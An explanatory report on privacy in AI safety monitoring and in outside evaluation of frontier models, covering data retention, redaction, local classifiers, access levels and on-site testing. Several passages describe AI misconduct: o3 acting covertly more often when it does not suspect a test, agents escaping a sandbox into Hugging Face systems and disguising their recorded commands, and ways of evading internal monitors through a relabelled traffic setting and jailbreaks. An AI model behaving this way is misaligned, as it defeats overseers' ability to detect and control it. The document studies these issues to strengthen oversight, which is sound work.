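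Some scanners avoid most of this risk by running on the customer's own build machines and sending the vendor only a list of findings. That list still needs protection until the customer has fixed the flaws on it.

### The record that detects misuse

Zero data retention protects users' data from theft and curious staff, but it also deletes evidence of misuse. An attacker can split the work across many conversations so that no single message looks alarming. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

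An account's history matters because weak evidence adds up across messages. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that an account sends ten messages, each of which an attacker is twice as likely to send as an ordinary user. If the messages are independent for each type of user, each one doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker. After one message the odds are 2 to 9,999, a probability of 0.02%, which would not justify a closer look. A service that keeps no history would stay at that estimate, because it judges each message alone. With all ten messages, the odds are $2^{10}$ to 9,999, or about 9.3%, which probably would justify a closer look.

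A monitoring service could keep the scores and delete the text. Anthropic does something like this under its zero-retention agreements, where it still stores the results of its safety classifiers. But once the text is gone, nobody can recheck it after learning of a new kind of attack. A classifier that judges one message at a time may also give harmless scores to every part of a harmful task that is split across messages.

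In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention by default for its most capable models. The change now applies to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and to Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's cloud. Customers keep their existing terms for older Claude models.

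Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations because campaigns such as espionage or data extortion only become visible across many requests. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them.

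The rule also applied to customers who used the model through other companies. When Fable 5 launched, AWS offered it on Bedrock only to customers who chose a setting that instructs AWS to retain data and share it with the model's developer. Anthropic says that data retained through Bedrock stays with AWS, so customers permit more sharing than Anthropic says happens.

Anthropic expected customers to dislike the change and wrote in a risk report, quoted by Axios, that it posed "real risks to our business success". In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026), an anonymous adviser to companies described their response as an "almost allergic reaction". Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that businesses generally saw the security value of retention, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to accept.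 One difficulty was that they have to notify their own customers and change contracts whenever they trust a new vendor with data. This work is part of $S$, the cost of safeguards, legal work and delay.

OpenAI publicly took the opposite position in August, saying it would keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models and previewing a system called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer stores the conversations on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across them. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can decide whether to share more.

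OpenAI and Anthropic differ less than this suggests. OpenAI's terms let it withdraw zero data retention from specific customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then store their content in encrypted logs that its staff can review only if the law requires it. It may also keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic has given eligible customers temporary zero data retention for the Fable models while it introduces its own alternative.

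That alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was in public beta by late November. Conversations are kept in the customer's cloud storage and encrypted with the customer's keys, and automated monitors search a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen logins. The alerts go to the customer's security team and contain neither prompts nor responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data stays within the provider's environment.

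Both systems reduce the number of people who can read a conversation, but the provider's software still reads it. A monitor that searches text for patterns normally has to decrypt it first, whoever owns the keys. The customer has to trust the provider to run the software it described and to keep no copy of the text. If the monitor ran in a secure enclave, the customer could check which software was reading the text.

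The two designs differ in who acts on an alert. OpenAI receives enough information to consider taking action against an account. Anthropic passes the alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic's design suits a bank whose employee's login has been stolen, since the bank wants to find the thief and has staff cleared to read its records. It would work less well if the customer itself were misusing the model, and Anthropic would then have to rely on its other safeguards.

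### How stored logs get out

A court can order a vendor to keep logs that it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that chats deleted by users might contain evidence. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers of the API, but not customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

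OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, about four and a half months after the order, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved. If a business sends a million messages a month and they are normally deleted after 30 days, an order of that length would increase the number stored from one million to about 5.5 million. In November, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that decision in January 2026.

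The order applied to a model developer's records, not those of a separate safety service. It is still directly relevant to safety checks because it covered API logs of the kind OpenAI keeps to detect abuse. Anthropic's 30-day rule has the same exception for legal duties, so a court could in principle extend that period too.

Attackers who broke in through Salesloft's chatbot, Drift, in August 2025 may have affected more than 700 organisations, according to Google's threat researchers. Cloudflare found that they had taken the text of its support cases, into which customers had sometimes pasted logs, passwords and keys. It searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens, all of which it replaced. It reported no suspicious use of them. A monitor that reads agents' transcripts could collect the same mixture of conversation and credentials.

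The third case, in November 2025, involved even less sensitive material. An attacker copied data from Mixpanel, an analytics vendor that measured how people used OpenAI's website for API customers and did no safety checks. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, outputs, passwords or access keys. Mixpanel detected the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told its customers the next day and stopped using Mixpanel. The incident exposed few secrets because OpenAI had not given Mixpanel any prompts.

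None of the three involved a safety service, so they don't show how often classifiers or monitors leak data. They do suggest that the damage depends on what data the service holds. The preservation order did not cover customers with zero data retention, and Mixpanel could lose only the few details it had. The support cases did more harm because people had put secrets into a system not built to hold them.

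### Removing names before sending

A business can remove names, telephone numbers and account numbers from a message before sending it. Redaction software usually combines fixed patterns, which work well for card numbers, with a language model that recognises names and addresses. It has to run on the business's own machines to keep the identifiers from the vendor. Google's Model Armor can also redact text, but only after Google has received the original. Its basic setting detects identifiers but doesn't remove them, and it covers only six types, including card numbers and US social security numbers but not people's names.

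Suppose that a business sends one million messages, that 20% contain an identifier, and that the software fails on 1% of those. Then

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.20 \times 0.01 = 2{,}000$$

messages still arrive with an identifier in them. That is 99% fewer than the 200,000 that would have arrived without redaction, though it will be little comfort to the 2,000 people concerned if the vendor suffers a breach.

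The 1% has to be a rate per message, but vendors may report how often their software misses a single identifier. If each of the 200,000 messages contains three identifiers and the software misses each one independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in a message is $1-0.99^3$, or about 3%, so about 5,940 messages would still contain an identifier after redaction.

People can still be identifiable after every name is removed. "The only heart surgeon in our town" contains no name, and a draft contract is still confidential without the parties' names. The judges in the New York Times case accepted de-identification as sufficient protection for chats, but those chats went to lawyers under a court's confidentiality order, which would not stop someone who stole the chats from using them.

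Redaction can also remove information a safety classifier needs. A threat that includes a real person's address is more alarming than one without it. Replacing each identifier with a label, such as "address 1", keeps some of that meaning. If the business always uses the same label for the same person, the vendor can also connect messages across sessions without being told who sent them. However, the vendor then has a longer history it could use to guess who the sender is.

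Another way to send less is to convert the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and send only that. A classifier can learn to tell embeddings of harmful text from those of harmless text. Although a person can't read the list, software can recover much of the text from it. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained a model that guesses a text from its embedding, computes the embedding of the guess, and uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess over several rounds. For passages about two dozen words long, it recovered the exact text 92% of the time. It also recovered full names from the embeddings of a set of clinical notes.

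Longer texts are harder to reconstruct from their embeddings, and the researchers found that adding a little random noise to the embeddings spoiled most reconstructions while barely affecting search. They did not test the effect on safety classification, where a small change in wording may change the verdict. A business should protect embeddings of sensitive text as it would the text itself. Creating embeddings also requires a model, and a business that can run that model on its own machines may be able to run the classifier there too.

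### Running the classifier at home

Meta's Llama Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are open-weight classifiers, so anyone can download and run them. Llama Guard labels a conversation "safe" or "unsafe" and, if it is unsafe, gives the category of harm. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the business writes its own policy, and the model reasons about whether each message breaks it. The business can change the policy without retraining the model.

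Their developers' tests suggest that such models can compete with much larger hosted ones. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged messages that are really harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On Meta's own English test in 2024, Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, scored 0.94 and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless replies. OpenAI's GPT-4, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 0.81 and wrongly flagged 15%. Meta had trained Llama Guard 3 on its own definitions of harm, which the test also used, so GPT-4 was at a disadvantage.

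OpenAI also tried a harder task, in which a model had to apply several policies to a message at once and get every one right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of messages and the smaller on 43.6%, against 43.2% for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading hosted model. The local models did about as well as GPT-5, but all three failed on more than half the messages. OpenAI cautioned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard at a specific job. Neither test compared the local models with Model Armor, Azure AI Content Safety or Bedrock Guardrails, so a business choosing between them would have to try each on a sample of its own messages.

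The running cost depends mostly on how busy the machine is. Suppose a business screens a million messages a month, each 200 tokens long (a token is a fragment of a word). A hosted service that charges \$0.10 per million tokens would cost \$20. A rented graphics processor that costs \$2 an hour and screens 10,000 tokens a second could do the work in under six hours, for about \$11. But customers expect an immediate reply, so the processor has to be available all month, which costs about \$1,440. A business with a hundred times the traffic would pay the hosted service \$2,000 and could probably manage with a few processors. These prices are illustrative (OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free), and they leave out the wages of the people who maintain the system, which may be the largest item for a small business.

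The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which a good desktop computer may have. Microsoft also allows customers to run Azure AI Content Safety on their own premises, so a business can use a commercial product without sending its text to Microsoft's cloud.

Local screening eases the conflict over retention because the business can keep its own logs for as long as it likes and search them for patterns across sessions without giving anyone else a copy. But the business can't see what its attackers do elsewhere. If someone uses stolen accounts at five companies, each company's monitor records a separate user, while a provider that serves all five might connect them. In its September threat report, which Pogorelec cites, Anthropic described an operation that targeted about 50 organisations.

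Even with a local classifier, if the language model behind the chatbot is hosted, its provider still receives every prompt and may store it for 30 days. Keeping the text inside the business requires a local language model too. Companies have grown more interested in local models since the dispute over retention. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the consultancy Optiv, told Forlini that companies are "trading control for responsibility". Forlini reports that running a model locally takes more expertise and can mean giving up the strongest capabilities.

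### Who must be trusted

With hosted screening, the pharmacy relies on the classifier vendor to delete text when it promised to, restrict its staff's access and return honest verdicts. It also relies on the vendor's cloud provider and network subcontractors to keep the text confidential, and on its own administrators not to turn on logging and forget to turn it off. If the vendor has a breach, the pharmacy will usually learn of it from the vendor, as OpenAI did from Mixpanel, or from the attackers. It has hardly any way to discover that a vendor has kept text it promised to discard. It can partly test for this by putting a fake access key in some messages and watching whether anyone tries to use it, but the test misses retained text if nobody tries the key.

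If the pharmacy screens text locally, the classifier vendor no longer sees it. The pharmacy still has to trust the publisher of the weights to have made a sound classifier without a hidden flaw, and it has to trust the software that runs the classifier. If it rents the machine, it still has to trust the cloud provider too. The pharmacy's own staff would have to notice a breach, since no vendor is monitoring for one.

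For a small business like the pharmacy, screening messages locally can be riskier than sending them to a vendor. The pharmacy holds its customers' messages either way, so local screening removes one holder but gives the pharmacy another system to maintain. Suppose the pharmacy has a 3% chance of a leak and the vendor an independent 1% chance, which makes the combined chance about 4%. If the pharmacy screens locally and maintains the extra system badly, its own chance of a leak might rise to 5%.

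## Structured access: testing a model the developer keeps

A pharmacy can run Llama Guard on its own machines because Meta releases the weights, but companies usually won't share the weights of their most capable models with outside evaluators. In most outside testing, the model therefore stays on the developer's machines and the evaluator sends it questions over a network.

Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. The developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how a user interacts with an AI system. Some controls govern use, such as who may log in and for what purpose. Others stop the user from altering or reproducing the model, because someone with an altered copy could ignore the rules on use.

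The approach works because people can use a model without having a copy of the file. Open release gives them the file permanently. Releasing most of the file works no better. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive replies, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane points out that people either couldn't use it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and could use all of it.

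An ordinary customer interface is already a form of structured access, and Shevlane's main early example was the one OpenAI built for GPT-3. But a customer gets the model only after release, with its filters on, and the developer may later replace it with a new version. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published research and interviewed researchers to find out what else outsiders need. They recommended a research interface that would also show token probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available, offer related models of different sizes, and provide more information about how the developer trained them. They left out access to the model's internals, which they considered too sensitive, while the methods for studying them were still immature. Much of the argument since the paper appeared in October 2023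 has been about whether leaving them out is still right.

### How a research interface works

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an unreleased model can help with cyberattacks. The developer checks who the testers are and what they plan to do, then gives each one a login that works only for the functions the test needs. Bucknall and Trager suggest reserving the most sensitive functions for researchers who have earned more trust. A board separate from the developer's research could decide who qualifies.

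The simplest function is sampling, in which the tester sends a prompt and receives an answer. The model writes its answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

An interface that shows these probabilities can greatly reduce the number of times a tester must query the model. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of choosing the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard error of an estimate from $n$ answers is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so a tester who sees only answers must ask nearly 10,000 times to reduce the standard error to 0.1 percentage points. A tester who sees the probabilities needs to ask only once. The reduction is much smaller for long answers, because a model can phrase the same instructions in very many ways.

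For fine-tuning, the tester uploads examples and the developer's machines train a copy of the model on them. The tester can use the altered copy, but it stays on the developer's machines. Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that safety training has suppressed. A deeper interface also lets the tester read activations, the numbers a model computes in its inner layers as it processes a prompt, and look for patterns such as those that accompany lying. It may also provide gradients, which show how small changes would push the model towards a chosen answer. Software can use gradients to search for prompts that defeat the safeguards. Shevlane describes a more cautious arrangement, in which the researcher sends an analysis program to the developer, who runs it and returns only the results.

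The developer usually limits how many queries each login can send, which slows down anyone trying to distil the model. The same limit can also cause an evaluator to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, an evaluator needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 1,000 conversations a day, that would take about 30 days.

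The interface also records what each account does, so that the developer can investigate a leak, and the accounts expire at the end of the month. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends both measures, as do Hurel and colleagues. Auditors in other industries already accept these measures.

### Three levels of access

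Charnock and colleagues sort outside access into three levels. Each level covers how deeply evaluators can work with the model, what the developer tells them and how much time they have.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it can find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Answers and the model's written reasoning; versions without safety training; filters it can switch off; basic facts about training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses and a rough idea of dangerous abilities | Harmful answers from the unprotected versions; some details of the safeguards |
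| AL2 (grey-box) | AL1, plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | Abilities that appear after fine-tuning; more precise estimates; weak points in the filters | Details of the model's design; ways round the safeguards |
| AL3 (white-box) | AL2, plus activations, gradients, direct access to the filters, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data; more than 20 business days | Hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance that answers alone may not reveal | Parts of the weights; training methods; prompts that defeat the safeguards |

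Even AL1 gives a tester much more than a customer gets. A dishonest tester with a version of the model that never refuses could use it to plan a real cyberattack without stealing anything, so the depth of access is an imperfect guide to how dangerous that access is.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. They consider AL2 within reach for the leading companies, but found no public case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026. Testing time was often short too. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access of one kind doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of another. For example, a tester who sees only the model's answers will struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's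 behaviour), even with full documentation of the training data.

### Whether answers are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues for deeper access, and later work builds on its argument. A language model accepts far more prompts than anyone could try, so a tester who sees only answers has to guess which prompts matter. The tester also can't tell whether a safe reply came from the model or from a filter around it, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter.

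Their remedy lets the developer keep the weights. Under what they call de facto white-box access, an evaluator can run any analysis on the model through an interface but can't copy the weights. In their comparison of testing techniques, this allows everything that full white-box access does except copying.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box testing is the minimum for a useful audit. It works on any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. They leave open when an audit needs deeper access. They also argue that the results are sure to reflect how a system would behave in practice, but this claim has become harder to defend now that models can often recognise a test.

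Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, presents evidence that this recognition changes behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, it acted covertly in 24.2% of cases, up from 13.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator with standard black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it cannot edit the model's reasoning.

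A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic found signs of this in the activations of its Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, while the model mentioned being in a test at a rate of 0.8%. These figures are harder to interpret than the o3 results because activations are indirect evidence of what a model has recognised.

Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, to fine-tuning, and to versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's suspicion that it is in a test, outsiders should be able to do the same. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the o3 experiment is good evidence that a tester who sees only a model's answers can get a falsely reassuring result.

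However, every added function gives a thief something to exploit. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights without much difficulty, which would defeat the purpose of keeping them on the developer's machines. More functions also mean more software that may have flaws. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. They think contracts and technical controls can probably contain these risks, but this is a judgement, because there are no public figures for leaks through research interfaces.

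### What deeper access buys

The value of seeing inside a model depends on what the evaluator is looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this in three simulated audits. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and varied how far into the model it could see, how many queries it had, and its size, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

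The first audit estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, in 1,650 small classifiers. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so collecting more outputs is the natural way to measure it.

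In the second audit, the probe had to detect when the developer returned the model's response to a different input from the one requested. Goyal and colleagues measured the chance that the probe would rate a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one (AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). A probe that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.50, however many queries it had. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05.

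The third audit looked for lies in replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers scored 0.90 on average. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, though scores for one model, Mistral, kept improving. A developer might therefore give an evaluator a single layer, keep the rest private and lose little of the test's accuracy.

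The researchers had instructed the models to tell these lies. When Goyal and colleagues tried the probes on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind some probes did no better than guessing. This is a problem for Apollo's argument, because although access to activations lets evaluators look for hidden deception, a detector trained on known lies may miss the ones they most want to find. The first two audits also used tiny classifiers with five inputs, so their results may not apply to language models.

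### What a customer can extract

Even an ordinary customer interface can reveal part of the model behind it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, in a mathematically equivalent form for under \$20. This also revealed each model's width, the number of values it passes to its final layer (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage). The researchers found the width of the more advanced GPT-3.5 Turbo for under \$200 and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than \$2,000 in queries. Google's PaLM-2 was also vulnerable.

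The final layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could run a chatbot with it alone. But a model's width is a clue to its total size, which developers often keep secret. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

The attack relied on functions that showed token probabilities or let customers adjust them. Evaluators want these functions, and removing them for everyone would make tests less precise. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers keep offering the probabilities to evaluators under contracts that forbid extraction. They also say software might be able to detect the systematic querying such an attack requires.

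### What the developer can read

An evaluator's questions normally reach the developer's machines in readable form, and the log that the developer uses to detect theft may also keep a copy of them. If the questions later end up in the training data, the test is contaminated. Suppose a model can solve 20% of a set of problems without training on them. If its developer trains it on 30% of the problems and it then gets all of those right, it will score $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2$, or 44%. In a test for dangerous knowledge, contamination could instead make the score too low. A developer could train its model to refuse the test questions, and the model would look safe while still answering similar ones.

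Contamination has distorted real scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular test set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, though the leading models of the time showed little sign of the effect. GSM8K's questions were public, so they could have entered training data from the internet without anyone intending it.

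The dispute over FrontierMath shows that people can doubt a test result even when the questions are private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the benchmark's very hard mathematics problems, which the research group Epoch AI had assembled, up from about 2% for earlier models. In January 2025, critics pointed out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check the results. It also admitted that it should have been more open about the arrangement. No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken the agreement, but outsiders could not confirm that it had kept it.

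Deeper access does not solve this half of the mutual privacy problem. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the safeguards suggested by Casper and colleagues keep the model on the developer's servers, so the evaluator's questions have to go there too. Evaluators can hardly insist on better terms while testing is voluntary, because the developer can refuse to take part. A badly drafted legal duty could reverse the imbalance and force developers to expose their models. A neutral intermediary could protect both sides' secrets, but developers would have to give up some control. The double-blind tests of Google's model used secure enclaves for the same purpose.

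Keeping the questions secret also doesn't stop a developer from gaming a scoring method it knows. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, an evaluator judges a classifier only by the share of harmful messages it catches, and the developer improves the score by making the classifier flag more messages, harmful or not.

### Remote queries on training data

Evaluators sometimes need to know what was in a model's training data. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical graphics. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this is less impressive if the training data contained many TikZ drawings of animals, which an outsider can't check.

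OpenMined, the non-profit behind the Dailymotion pilot, and the research group EleutherAI showed how an outsider might check training data for risks without reading it. EleutherAI hosted a private collection of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI safety institute had supplied some about three biological agents, chosen as fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous pathogens. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes a procedure much like the one in the Dailymotion pilot. The evaluator wrote a search program using made-up data. EleutherAI then approved the program, ran it on the real documents and inspected the results before releasing a summary.

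The program used a standard keyword method that favours documents that use a search term often, if the term is rare in other documents. It flagged roughly 60 documents.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |

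The search was good enough for its purpose, which was to show that the material was there. It would be less reliable as evidence that a developer had removed all such material, because it missed between 21% and 43% of the relevant documents, and EleutherAI notes that large models can learn from even a few related documents. The collaborators could calculate these error rates only because they knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator searching a company's real training data would not know this, so OpenMined advises measuring a program's accuracy beforehand.

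As in the Dailymotion pilot, the evaluator had to reveal its program, and a list of search terms chosen by weapons experts could itself be sensitive. The evaluator also had no proof that EleutherAI had run the program as written or on the promised data, which OpenMined identifies as a problem for future work.

### Taking the developer's word

Under structured access, the developer relies on the evaluator's staff to protect their logins and not to extract the model or misuse versions without safeguards. The developer has a fair chance of catching a breach because the interface records every query. The evaluator has to trust the developer to apply the settings it asked for, to return the model's real answers, and not to study its questions or train on them. The evaluator has no comparable log of what the developer does, so it might learn of a breach only from a whistleblower or a suspiciously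 good score. If the developer rents its machines, both sides also depend on the cloud provider.

The evaluator also has only the developer's word that the model it tests is the one the public will get. Bucknall and colleagues explain that developers have a motive to switch models, because the version that performs best in a safety test may not be the one that customers find most useful. Even an honest developer may keep changing the model during a month of testing. In April 2025, Epoch tested OpenAI's newly released o3 and got a FrontierMath score of about 10%, compared with the 25% that OpenAI had announced. Epoch thought that differences in computing power and in the set of problems might explain the gap. But OpenAI confirmed to the creators of the ARC-AGI puzzles that the released model was also different from the one they had tested in December.

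Bucknall and colleagues propose giving each model version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. An evaluator could then name the exact version it tested, and customers could see whether they were using the same one. But until someone can prove cryptographically that an identifier belongs to a particular model, the developer could attach the same identifier to two different models. The cheating-developer audit by Goyal and colleagues suggests that a model's internals can help expose false responses, but a developer determined to deceive could try to fake the internals too.

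An evaluator can also repeat its test on the public model after release. Suppose a model solved 60% of 500 questions before release and solves 50% afterwards. The difference is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a new filter could have caused it as easily as a different model. The check works worst for dangerous abilities, because the released model's safeguards will block many of the questions. The evaluator also has to show its secret questions to the developer a second time.

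## On-site evaluation: bringing the tester to the model, or the model to the tester

Under structured access, an evaluator works from its own office and sees only what the developer's interface shows. In an on-site evaluation, one side hosts the test and usually controls the building, the network and the machines. The host can then decide who enters the building and what devices they carry, and can stop data from leaving over the network. Control of the machines matters most, because whoever administers a computer can normally read whatever runs on it.

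If the evaluator travels to the developer, the weights, logs and source code stay where they are, but the evaluator has to run its secret tests on the developer's machines. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator instead, the tests stay secret, but the evaluator's side then holds a copy of the weights. In the notation of the mutual privacy problem, the first arrangement protects only $P_M$ and the second protects only $P_E$.

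### Inside the developer's building

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer would notice if one of its own AI agents misbehaved. Developers use agents to write code and run experiments, and they use other models to monitor what the agents do. Customers can't access those monitors, so the evaluator sends two people to the developer's office.

The developer checks the visitors' backgrounds beforehand, and both sides sign an agreement on what the visitors may examine. On arrival, the visitors hand in their phones and laptops and receive laptops that the developer manages. Their logins open only the systems the assessment needs, a log records what they do, and the logins stop working on an agreed date. An employee may sit with them while they use the most sensitive systems. If they want to take out notes or a chart, someone at the developer reads the material first and removes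 anything the agreement protects.

Other fields already use similar arrangements, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the AI policy institute GovAI, collects examples. European Central Bank inspectors get a lockable room inside the bank they are inspecting and read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices and may not take copies away.

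Screening what visitors take out protects large files much better than ideas. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and the developer lets out one megabyte of notes a day, a visitor would need more than 5,000 years to smuggle out the weights. But a visitor can remember a training method, even one unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest seating visitors away from unrelated work and making them wait before they can join a competitor. They argue that a visitor with a strict enough waiting period could pose less of this risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

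### Why a visitor might see more

Charnock and colleagues argue for embedded assessors mainly because working inside the developer allows deeper access under stronger security. Remote testing often needs a login that works over the internet, and anyone who steals it can use it from anywhere. If the login works only on a company laptop inside the building, the developer can grant it more access with less risk.

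In the earlier illustrative example, looking inside the model raised the chance of catching a defect from 0.3 to 0.5 and the chance of a leak from 2% to 3%, so the check was worth having if $H$, the harm averted, exceeded $1.2L$. If doing the same work on site reduced the chance of a leak to 1%, $H$ would only have to exceed $0.4L$. Vetting, rooms and supervision also cost money. If they came to 1% of $L$, the threshold would be $0.8L$, still lower than for the remote check. No one has published leak rates for on-site assessments, so the size of the benefit is a guess.

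The other argument is that some dangers exist only in a developer's live systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model just before release could not have caught this, because it arose much earlier in development. A developer could build a replica of its internal systems for remote testers, but those systems change constantly, and the testers would have trouble checking the replica's accuracy.

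### What the first visitors found

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of its internal monitoring. The monitors read only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent able to change a single setting could have removed the label and avoided them. A separate bug left subagents (helpers that an agent starts for parts of a task) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of METR finding it. Simple jailbreaks also fooled the monitors reliably, even when METR warned the monitor about the attack.

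METR said the labelling flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR included the findings in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which otherwise drew largely on tests of the models and information from developers. The pilot is good evidence that a visitor can find things a questionnaire would miss, but weaker evidence that the visitor has to be on site, because no one gave a remote tester access to the same systems and staff for comparison.

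The second visit went less smoothly. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face incident. They had planned two days on site but needed six. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. Reading the entries alone, at ten seconds each, would take one person more than 400 eight-hour days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents were often unreliable and cost about \$400,000 to run.

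The investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, the agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands differ from what they had done. OpenAI let the investigators return to fill some of the gaps, but working on site could not give them records that did not exist.

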